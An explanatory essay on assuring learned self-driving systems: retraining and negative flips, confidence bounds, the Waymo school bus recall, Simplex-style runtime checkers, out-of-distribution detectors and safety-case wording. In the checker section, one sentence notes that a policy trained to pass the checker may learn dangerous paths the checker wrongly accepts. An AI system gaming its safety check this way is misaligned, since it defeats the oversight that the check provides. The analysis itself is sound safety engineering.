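The gap between generative simulation and reality can be measured wherever a real test is possible. Xiaomi compared the same policies in both, so Oefinger and colleagues go too far when they call the gap immeasurable. The shuttle's team could move a dummy out from behind a van on a test track a hundred times, recreate each run in the simulator and compare the stopping distances. It could not do this for a tornado, so a simulated tornado can reveal a fault in the policy but cannot support an estimate of its failure rate. One of Waymo's ten lessons is that nothing substitutes for fully autonomous driving, because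 it reveals situations that simulations may unintentionally smooth over.

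## What retraining does to existing evidence

Road miles and simulated runs are evidence about the release that produced them, meaning one fixed version of the trained models and code. Developers keep replacing releases to fix faults and add abilities. How much of the old evidence applies to the new release depends on what they changed and whether anyone can work out what else the change affects.

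### Fixing code and fixing data

Suppose tests show that cars ahead can brake at 10 m/s², but the following-distance component assumes at most 8. An engineer changes that number to 10, which increases the required gap by *w*²/80, where *w* is the speed of the car in front, or 5 m at 20 m/s. The team repeats the tests that involve the gap and keeps the other results. Tests of the unit that reads the speeds, for example, remain valid because that unit has not changed. The change may also have effects outside the code, such as other drivers cutting into the longer gap, but the engineer knows that the vehicle will follow at a longer distance and can look for the consequences.

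A data fix has no such boundary. A very small pedestrian detector is enough to show why. It scores each object as

score = *w*₁ × upright shape + *w*₂ × wheels

and reports a pedestrian if the score exceeds 0.5. The weights are 1.0 and 0.2, and the detector misses wheelchair users. The team adds pictures of them and continues training, which changes each weight in proportion to the matching feature in the new pictures. Here *w*₁ rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and *w*₂ by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

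| Object | Upright shape | Wheels | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking adult | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Wheelchair user | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Wheeled litter bin | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

The detector now finds wheelchair users, but it also classifies litter bins as pedestrians, and the shuttle will brake for the bins. None of the new pictures contained a bin. In a network with two weights, an engineer could have calculated this side effect in advance, but in a real network the team has to find such effects by testing. Even retraining on unchanged data can alter some responses if the random seed is different.

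Hand-written code loses some of its traceability when it works alongside learned components. If a retrained prediction network gives different forecasts, an unchanged hand-written planner will receive different inputs and may behave in new ways.

### New failures behind a better average

Suppose a team replays 100,000 logged scenarios with both the old and new releases. The old release fails 1,000 of them and the new one fails 700, so the failure rate has dropped by 30%. These totals don't show how many of the 700 failures are in scenarios the old release passed, which could be any number from 0 to 700. Comparing the releases scenario by scenario gives the number, which in this example is 200.

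| | New release passes | New release fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release passed | 98,800 | 200 | 99,000 |
| Old release failed | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 99,300 | 700 | 100,000 |

The 200 new failures may matter more than the 500 repairs. If the log contains 400 stops for school buses and 100 of the new failures are among them, the new release fails at least a quarter of those stops. The repaired cases might mostly be ones where the vehicle waited too long at a junction. Weighting failures by severity helps, but only for scenarios in the log.

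Some of the 200 new failures may also be due to chance. In closed-loop simulation, other road users may behave slightly differently in each run, so a borderline scenario can pass once and fail the next time. The team can measure this by running the old release twice. If 150 scenarios pass the first time and fail the second, 200 new failures between releases are only weak evidence that retraining had an effect.

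Image-recognition researchers call such cases negative flips. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined them as test samples that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. They argued that consistency between versions can matter as much in practice as a lower overall error. Flips occur because training minimises an average. As *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains, this does not constrain the model on any specific sample or region of its inputs. The same paper extends the idea to robustness, which a model can lose on particular samples after an update. A formal proof that the old network was robust around an image therefore has to be repeated for the new weights.

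Yan and colleagues' remedy, focal distillation, trains the new model to match the old one's outputs, with extra weight on samples that the old one classified correctly. Using several networks as the reference reduced negative flips further without making the new model less accurate. These methods do not eliminate negative flips, and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes another method. Most of this work is on classifying separate images. In driving, one changed response can also put the vehicle in situations that the old release never reached, so flip rates for image classifiers are a poor guide and developers have to measure their own.

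### When old evidence can support a new release

A working document from the UN talks, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, treats every retrained model as a new version of the system. Regulated vehicles do not learn incrementally while in service. After retraining, the manufacturer has to verify, validate and assess the system again, then distribute it as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156, which governs vehicle software updates. The new validation can still draw on some of what was learned from earlier releases.

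*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers how the failure history of an older system can inform the assessment of its replacement. It notes that engineers have long used such arguments for mechanical equipment, and that they are harder to make for software. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) points out that certification in many industries already accepts arguments of this kind, under names such as "proven in use" and "globally at least equivalent".

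The argument needs two beliefs. One is that the old release's failure rate was at most some value *ε*, and the other is that the new release is no worse. If the assessor holds them with confidence *C* and *φ*, then

confidence that the new rate is at most *ε* ≥ *C* + *φ* − 1

With 95% and 90%, the result is at least 85%. The formula makes no assumption about how the two beliefs are related. Because *C* cannot exceed 1, the guaranteed confidence cannot exceed *φ*. If an assessor is only 90% sure that retraining did no harm, another billion miles with the old release could not raise the guaranteed confidence above 90%.

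Miles driven by the new release have to supply the rest. Waymo's record is consistent with at most 0.03 serious crashes per million miles, against a human rate of 0.21. If an assessor treats the earlier releases as one system and is 85% confident that the new release stays within 0.03, the conservative method from the discussion of road miles requires about 6.7 million crash-free miles for 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. Without any prior evidence, the zero-failure bound requires 14.3 million. If *φ* is only 50%, the guaranteed prior confidence falls to 45% and the requirement rises to 17.5 million, so the old record no longer saves anything. (The example takes the 95% confidence in the old record as a probability, which is itself an assumption.)

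Using the old release's estimated failure rate as the starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new release is certainly no worse. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old release had 0.1 failures per million miles and a 10% chance that it had 10. If the rate was 0.1, the update changed nothing, and if it was 10, the update cut it to 2. The new release then drives a million miles without a failure. An assessor who still assumes the rate is either 0.1 or 10 will be over 99.999% sure that it is 0.1, because a vehicle with a rate of 10 would almost never drive that far without a failure. But a vehicle with a rate of 2 would do so 13.5% of the time, so the assessor should be only 98.4% sure. The improvement made the bad case harder to detect, and the assessor's remaining doubt is too small by a factor of nearly 3,000.

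The surroundings can change too. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the no-worse-than assumption to a vehicle that collected its evidence in autumn and winter and will now operate in spring and summer. The assessor may have good reasons to believe that failures are no more likely in the new conditions, and the method combines that belief with weighted evidence from after the change, but someone still has to justify the belief. A code fix can be justified by a derivation and a review, whereas the justification for a retrained policy consists largely of test comparisons like the one above. Finding 200 new failures in 100,000 scenarios would be compatible with a lower overall failure rate but not with the claim "no worse at school buses".

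Salako and Muhammad credit Bishop and others with formalising the staged growth described earlier as "confidence bootstrapping", in which each clean stretch of driving supports a claim about the next. Starting small limits the early risk, but after each update, the earlier driving supports claims about the new version only if the assessor can argue that the change made the vehicle no worse. If the assessor is 98% confident of this at each of ten updates, the guaranteed confidence that the tenth release is no worse than the original is only 80%, because in the worst case the ten doubts of 2% add up.

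### The school bus recall

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. Waymo's vehicles had a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release of 20 August 2025, deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes treated a vehicle waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the vehicle drove on. The feature had not caused this problem before the release. On this account, the update exposed a fault in a part of the system that it had not changed.

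Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded. In Atlanta on the same day, a vehicle stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off. A media report about the Atlanta incident prompted NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, to open a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA noted that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

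By then Waymo was analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and the fix reached all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It was meant to stop the system from prioritising traffic flow over staying stopped for a school bus.

*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November from lawyers for Austin's school district, counts 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. One vehicle passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours. The five later violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem, because some vehicles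 did not receive it until 17 November. To judge the fix, one would need to know which software release each vehicle was running at the time.

On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply with the district's demand, whether it had developed a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service. It told Axios that it believed the update had made its vehicles better than human drivers in these situations (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed one covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The filing lists no collisions and 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November.

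NHTSA had meanwhile requested, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), the software version involved in each incident, every relevant design change since March 2020 and the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. An assessor would need these records, and Waymo's engineers or the agency could use them to calculate a violation rate for each release.

Also in early December, the district let Waymo use its buses and parking lot. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for about four hours. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin, for *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that the session was a joint collection of data on light patterns and conditions, and that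 its performance had improved materially since the update. Such a session can supply new examples, but it can prove little about how often the system fails. Even if each car had approached a bus once a minute for four hours without an error, the 480 approaches would be consistent with a failure rate of 0.6%, and they would only cover driving in a parking lot.

The district's transportation director told School Transportation News that another two or three violations followed. By mid-January the district's total was 24, five more than on 20 November. If three of the eight weeks in between were holidays, the earlier average of 1.5 a week would have led to about eight more violations. Five or fewer would then occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so these counts alone cannot show whether the fix helped.

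### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the January incidents had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate. On 12 January, a Waymo vehicle without passengers was the first to stop for a school bus on a five-lane street in Austin. The vehicle then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The NTSB is also investigating a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route, and has not yet determined a probable cause.

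In the incident on 12 January, the driving system stopped correctly, but its confidence was too low for it to stay stopped without asking a person. Retraining might raise that confidence, but the person gave the wrong answer, and a safety case that covers only the trained models would miss that error. Waymo attributes the earlier incidents to an interaction between new predictions and an existing feature, but its recall report does not state whether it retrained a model or rewrote code, either in the update that introduced the problem or in the fix. No public source isolates training data as the cause of the violations, so the case documents an update that introduced new failures but does not prove that retraining caused them.

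Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone can trust the next announcement that a problem is solved. He roughly estimates that Waymo's vehicles passed school buses illegally perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, the opposite of Waymo's assessment. Neither comparison can be checked without knowing the number of encounters with school buses. Cities also differ in how they detect violations. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a violation. The Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, which could be due to good driving or few cameras.

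Koopman also argues that if the vehicles had always behaved this way, Waymo either did not know or did not act. If the behaviour was new, he argues, the company's earlier miles were driven with different software and did not show how the new release would treat school buses. Waymo's recall report supports the second possibility. Its vehicles had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the August release, and by Waymo's account those miles could not have revealed the problem. A claim about school buses therefore needs evidence from the release that is now on the road. The problem does not overturn the comparison of crash rates, since none of the events in the recall caused a collision.

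Koopman says one would expect a system based on end-to-end learning to struggle in rare situations that have their own traffic rules. For example, a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. But Koopman presents this as a question for the whole industry and warns against guessing the root cause before the NTSB has finished its investigation.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its preliminary evaluation with a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to determine whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the school bus incidents that followed it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo reported completing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software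 Fix* (2026) says the total is confidential.

Most of the incidents could have happened after the fix even if it greatly reduced their rate. If the count runs from mid-September 2025 to early November 2026, it covers about nine weeks before the fix was complete and fifty after. At an unchanged weekly rate, about 85% of the incidents would fall in the later period, even without allowing for school holidays or a growing fleet. A bare majority would mean that the weekly rate had dropped by about 80%, but that the vehicles were still doing what the recall was supposed to stop.

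Waymo responded that it had significantly improved its vehicles' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging for Austin, where cameras make violations easy to detect, but citations don't capture every violation, and the first event Waymo identified did not lead to one. If NHTSA finds the fix inadequate, it can press for a new or wider recall.

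## What runtime checks around a learned policy can guarantee

Retraining replaces the policy and weakens the evidence about it, so it helps to base part of the safety case on something that retraining does not change. A runtime check is a separate function on the vehicle that inspects the policy's inputs or proposed path and can override the policy. In the usual design, the policy proposes a path several times a second, and a simpler checker tests each path against physical limits and traffic rules. If a path fails, a fallback takes over, typically by braking to a stop. If the checker rejects every dangerous path and the fallback works, nobody has to prove anything about the policy.

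### The Simplex architecture

The idea comes from Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes its Simplex architecture as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Engineers initially wanted it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while the system ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

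Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A verified check then goes through the result once to confirm it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, regardless of how the fast program works.

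A program can check that a list is sorted by inspecting the list alone, but whether a steering command is correct depends on what happens next. Sha therefore sets a weaker condition, under which the system may execute a command of unknown quality as long as the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state. The Boeing 777, for example, has its own sophisticated controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

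For a car, the recoverable states are those from which it can stop without hitting anything. The journey begins in such a state. Before each step, the checker checks whether the car could still stop safely afterward. If it couldn't, the car instead carries out the stop that the previous check found possible. By induction, the car can always stop in time, whatever the planner proposes. The following-distance rule has the same form, because the rear car can stop safely from any gap of at least *d*.

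### The claims that replace the claim about the planner

With a checker in place, the safety case needs four other claims instead of the claim that the planner never proposes a dangerous path.

| Claim | Main evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle that obeys the rule avoids the harm, under listed assumptions | Proof | The car ahead brakes harder than assumed |
| The checker computes the rule correctly and in time, and planner faults cannot corrupt it | Code review, tests, timing analysis | The planner uses processor time that the checker needs |
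| The checker's inputs describe the road accurately enough | Statistical tests of perception | Perception places the car ahead 10 m too far away |
| The fallback works from every state that the checker allows | Proof, track tests | The vehicle stops on a level crossing |

Engineers can support the claims about the rule and its code with the methods they use for other hand-written components. That evidence remains valid when they retrain the planner, which is a large advantage over testing each release from scratch. They still have to monitor how each new release interacts with the checker, since it may trigger the fallback more often. If training rewards the policy for paths that the checker accepts, the policy may learn to propose dangerous paths that the checker wrongly accepts.

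### A car that is closer than it seems

The claim about inputs is usually the weakest. In the following-distance example, both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rule requires a gap of about 40.4 m. Suppose perception reports exactly that gap, but the front car is 10 m closer. The checker calculates correctly and approves the plan. If the front car then brakes as hard as the rule allows for, and the rear car responds no better than the rule requires, the rear car needs 10 m more to stop than it has. Braking at 4 m/s², it hits the front car at √(2 × 4 × 10) = 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h. Even a 1 m error would lead to an impact at 10 km/h.

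If perception fails to detect the front car, the checker has no gap to compare with *d* and approves a path straight through it. The rear car could then hit the stationary front car at the full 72 km/h.

Engineers can add the largest possible position error to the required gap, which makes the gap 50.4 m in the example. The proof then holds even when perception misplaces a car, but it assumes a limit on perception errors, and only samples can support that assumption. Adding a margin does not help when perception misses a car entirely.

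In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving, added a rule-based layer and drove a car with it in downtown San Francisco. The layer checks whether the car can physically follow the planned path, whether the path obeys traffic rules such as stopping at red lights, and whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If the path fails, the system generates alternatives that hold a speed, keep a distance or stop. It runs the same checks on these and picks the one that passes and is closest to the planner's original path.

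In simulation, the rule-based layer cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, a 95% reduction. Passing within 5 cm of something counted as a collision. But the simulated scenes came from recordings of what the car's perception system had detected. A pedestrian the system missed was absent from the simulation and could not be hit, so the 95% measures how well the rules correct the planner when perception has detected everyone.

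In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how many collisions a check misses when it relies on the planner's own perception. They ran four end-to-end planners on recorded drives and counted a plan as a collision if it came within 1 m of where another road user actually went. When they applied the same rule to the planners' own detections and forecasts, it flagged only 45–61% of these collisions. Between 10.6% and 20.7% of the collisions involved an object the planner had not detected. In many others, the planner detected the object but predicted its movement wrongly.

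Using another sensor reduces this dependence. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that applies a stopping distance based on the RSS rules to an existing end-to-end policy. The guard brakes for any solid object that radar detects on the planned path, even if the network has no category for it. In simulated rare situations, it raised the rate of successful trips by 15% and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. It still takes the planned path and most of its description of the scene from the network it guards. It also checks a narrower corridor when the path swings to one side, because it assumes the policy is steering around the obstacle.

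### A checker with its own perception

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper that Sha co-wrote, build on a design called Perception Simplex, which gives the checker its own perception. A program without machine learning groups the points from a laser scanner (lidar) into obstacles. Its geometry guarantees that it will detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least

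*kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the program. Suppose that *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 m for the hospital shuttle, which needs about 18 m to stop from 40 km/h. The guarantee then covers obstacles at least 0.38 m high. A person lying in the road may be lower than that, but the shuttle could extend the guarantee to lower obstacles by driving more slowly.

To test the design, Bansal and colleagues simulated a learned driver that fails to notice a parked obstacle in its lane. The driver hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the checker and in none with it. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. Bansal and colleagues call crossing traffic an open problem.

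They also prove that the checker can use learned lane positions without weakening the guarantee if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other. It must not use any output that the planner's obstacle detector depends on, because a single fault could then affect both the detector and the checker. The proof covers only a failure of obstacle detection. In the simulation, one end-to-end network supplied both lanes and obstacles, so an unusual scene might disturb both, which the guarantee does not cover.

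### When braking is the wrong response

A checker that stops the vehicle for everything would pass any test that contains only real dangers. Bansal and colleagues therefore also placed an obstacle in the neighbouring lane, where it was harmless. The learned driver finished all ten runs without a checker but only one with the lidar checker, which made emergency stops for the obstacle. It finished seven when the checker also used lane positions. In another simulator, the checker gave the planner the obstacle's position so that the planner could find a route around it, and the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs.

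With Vitelli and colleagues' rules, uncomfortable braking dropped from 312.8 to 24.2 events per 1,000 miles, but the car fell behind the human driver's pace 29.5% more often. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) treats needless interventions as a loss of availability. They can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

Suppose that in every million kilometres a planner proposes 100 paths that would each cause a crash, and the checker misses one of them. The checker also stops the vehicle needlessly once every 1,000 km, and one in 500 of these stops leads to a rear-end crash. If the fallback otherwise always works, the vehicle has three crashes per million kilometres instead of 100, and two of them come from needless stops. A stricter setting that halved the missed paths but doubled the needless stops would raise the total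 to 4.5. The best setting therefore depends on both error rates, and readers can't judge it from a safety case that reports only the dangers caught.

The assumptions behind a runtime check affect both performance and safety. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren) points out that worst-case assumptions can make a vehicle perform poorly, while assuming that other people obey the rules can make it unsafe.

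Sometimes a correct alarm does not prevent a crash, even if the car brakes in response. Xiong and colleagues attached several monitors to UniAD, an end-to-end planner, and had alarms brake the car to a stop. Their learned monitor uses the planner's internal values as well as its predictions. The table shows the percentage of simulated emergencies that ended in a collision.

| Other road user | No monitor | Rule applied to the planner's predictions | Learned monitor |
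|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Approaching from the side | 70.0 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Approaching head-on | 85.2 | 81.6 | 55.6 |
| Average | 63.9 | 33.3 | 23.7 |

Stopping works very well for a stationary obstacle, but a car approaching in the same lane may still hit the stopped vehicle. A fallback for head-on traffic must steer as well as brake, which makes it harder to verify. Every scenario in this test was dangerous, so the results do not show how often the monitors would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

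### Duties without a geometric rule

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing runtime checks for driving mainly cover collisions, staying on the road and whether a manoeuvre is feasible. The checker in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a typical example, moves the vehicle's outline along the planned path and looks for overlaps with the predicted positions of detected road users. The predictions assume that other drivers keep their steering and pedals unchanged. The checker also gives no lane-keeping credit to a path that ends more than 1.5 m from the centre of a lane.

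When a police officer holds up a hand at a green light, a geometric checker would still approve driving on if the vehicle would hit nobody, stay within the speed limit and keep to its lane. If the officer instead waves traffic through a red light, the red-light rules in both SafetyNet and Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard would stop the vehicle even though its planner had understood the gesture.

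Engineers can write the rule "obey police officers", but no formula determines whether a person is an officer, whether a movement is an order, or whether the order is meant for this vehicle. A checker would need a learned component to decide, and engineers would again have to state an error rate for that component. The rule for school buses is more precise, but a collision check would not enforce it either. The vehicle in Austin that passed a bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer hit nobody, so a check for collisions alone could well have approved its path.

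### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Some runtime checks inspect the policy's input instead of its path. A detector of unfamiliar input (an out-of-distribution detector) scores how unusual each camera image or lidar scan is, and the vehicle can slow down or stop when the score passes a threshold. The simplest detectors use the network's own confidence and treat low confidence as a warning. Others measure how far the network's internal values for the new scene are from its values for the training scenes. Developers can also run several versions of a network and measure how much their outputs differ, or train a second network to predict when the first is failing.

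*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) compared several of these methods on a lidar detector. It counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed a road user in the area ahead or misplaced one by more than 3 m, which happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames. Given one failed frame and one good frame, a useful score should rank the failed one as more suspicious. The detector's confidence did so only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance, probably because failed frames tend to contain more objects and the score used the most confident detection in each frame. Distance to similar training frames ranked the pair correctly 62% of the time, and a network trained to recognise failures from four successive frames did so 70% of the time.

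The threshold determines how many false alarms this best monitor raises. The last column follows from the number of good and failed frames.

| Failed frames detected | Good frames wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

If frames were flagged at random, 15% of the alarms would be correct, and the monitor does barely better than that when it has to detect nearly every failure. A vehicle that braked at each alarm would hardly move. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supporting signal, not a safety mechanism on its own.

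Xiong and colleagues' monitor predicts collisions directly and does better. On recorded drives, it detected 34–54% of dangerous episodes, depending on the planner, while raising one false alarm every two minutes. When set to detect 71–84%, it raised one every 30 seconds. The test recordings contained only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour. A more general measure of uncertainty is based on how much the plan varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off. In the simulated emergencies, this measure was no better than guessing.

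Better detectors are likely, but none can work for every possible shift. Suppose the training data contain dry weather and heavy rain but no drizzle. Drizzle might be part of the policy's normal conditions and missing from the data only by chance, or it might be a new condition that the policy cannot handle. The training data would be identical in both cases, so a detector built from them would treat drizzle the same way in both and be wrong in one.

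*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that this problem can remain even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and developers can collect unlimited familiar examples. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves related impossibility results. Both papers also identify conditions under which detection is possible. One is that every unfamiliar input differs from all familiar ones by at least some fixed amount. An elephant on the road might meet this condition, but a police officer using a slightly different gesture might not.

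These theorems do not rule out detectors for particular shifts, such as fog or a dirty camera, and a safety case can include a measured detection rate for each. Unfamiliarity is also only a rough indicator of danger. Gyllenhammar and colleagues list adequate anomaly detection and reliable estimates of perception uncertainty among the open problems in their safety argument. A checker that accepts or rejects planned paths depends on both, because it needs a reliable description of the situation.

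### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Companies disagree about whether a learned policy needs a separate checker. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". Thirumalai argued that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car, unlike a chatbot, cannot start again after a mistake. Thirumalai is right that scale matters. A fault that occurs once in a million miles appears about four times a week in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, but only about twice a year in a fleet that drives 40,000 a week. But Waymo's comparison is unsupported, because the company gives no test results for the end-to-end systems it tried.

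The dispute is partly about what "end-to-end" means. Guan and colleagues note that the term now covers many designs, including some with readable intermediate outputs and safety filters. Waymo trains its foundation model end to end, but uses the model's readable lists of objects and road features for safety checks while the vehicle drives. Waymo's objection is therefore to systems that turn sensor data directly into steering commands without a separate check.

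Waymo's vehicles have a validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls it independent and a "hard backstop", but also says it is "AI-based" and uses techniques that include reinforcement learning. If learned parts decide whether a path is acceptable, the safety case needs their error rates, and retraining them weakens the old evidence, as retraining the planner does. The layer's independence is also uncertain, because the foundation model that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them. Waymo does not specify how far the layer relies on those signals, what share of dangerous paths it catches or how often it intervenes needlessly.

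A learned checker can cover duties that a geometric rule cannot, which may be why Waymo chose one. But its vehicles still entered closed freeway lanes in October and November 2026, after it had described the checker. The checker evidently did not prevent those entries, and the public record does not show whether it failed to recognise the closures or had no rule that covered them.

NVIDIA's Halos safety system runs an end-to-end model beside a modular stack, according to a company product brief (NVIDIA, 2025). Safety guardrails and signals about anomalies and uncertainty help determine whether the vehicle follows the end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing the company's Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. The best argument for this design is that two systems built in different ways are less likely to make the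 same mistake. That depends on how much training data and sensor input they share. Neither document gives figures for how often the two systems fail together.

Mobileye's researchers argued for explicit rules when they proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. The best argument for their approach is that anyone can inspect the proofs and their assumptions, although engineers still have to show by testing that sensing is reliable.

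Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi develop end-to-end systems that the companies say are capable of humanlike reasoning, and that Tesla relies on cameras alone. Any runtime checker in a camera-only car would have to use the same cameras, although it could process the images differently. The article does not describe any runtime checks at these companies, though they may have some.

There are good reasons to rely on a single learned model. A list of objects omits details that may matter, and every hand-written rule needs exceptions for officers directing traffic, roadworks and blocked lanes. Vitelli and colleagues, who used a rule-based fallback themselves, argue that hand-engineered planners scale poorly to new places, while learned ones improve with data. A model that understood the whole scene could also avoid some of the needless stops that a simple checker causes. Axios notes that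 Waymo's preferred safety standards favour a company with a long head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still show that a faster path exists.

However well an end-to-end system drives, a company that relies on one without a checker still has to support its safety case with statistical evidence about the whole policy, and renew that evidence for each release. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime enforcement as a complement to testing and verification, because realistic learned systems still can't be completely verified. For hazards that a simple rule covers and an independent sensor can detect, such as a large stationary obstacle, a checker supports a stronger safety claim than testing the policy can. Handling hand signals and closed lanes currently depends on learned recognition, with or without a checker.

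## How published safety cases word the claim

A team has to write down the claim that its mix of tests, road miles and runtime checks supports. The wording of that claim varies widely among the safety cases that researchers and companies have published.

The AMLAS process from the University of York guides teams in building a safety case for one learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a stop-sign detector. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) follows AMLAS and presents a complete case for the learned part of SMIRK, which brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) and its release criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and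 colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the University of Warwick and a co-author from Wayve worked out parts of a case for AV2.0, Wayve's end-to-end system, in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025). *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a case for SimLingo, a research model that drives from camera images and accepts instructions in ordinary language.

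| Case | Claim | Situations | Evidence | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign detector (AMLAS) | The detector meets its share of the vehicle's safety requirements | UK roads, with stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and light | Illustrative tests and proofs | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| SMIRK | The system brakes if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian | A simulated country road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian | 208,884 verification images and 76 simulated drives | The same four properties |
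| Waymo | The remaining risk of a release is not unreasonable | The area, vehicle and software under review | Twelve criteria and a decision by senior staff | No condition in the public announcement |
| AV2.0 | The vehicle is acceptably safe because it meets its requirements | The documented ODD | Requirements, résumés and audit reports | A score for the dataset, based on the ODD |
| SimLingo | The system is sufficiently safe to use | The CARLA simulator | Hazard analysis and system documentation | No condition among the contexts described |

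### From "safe" to a threshold

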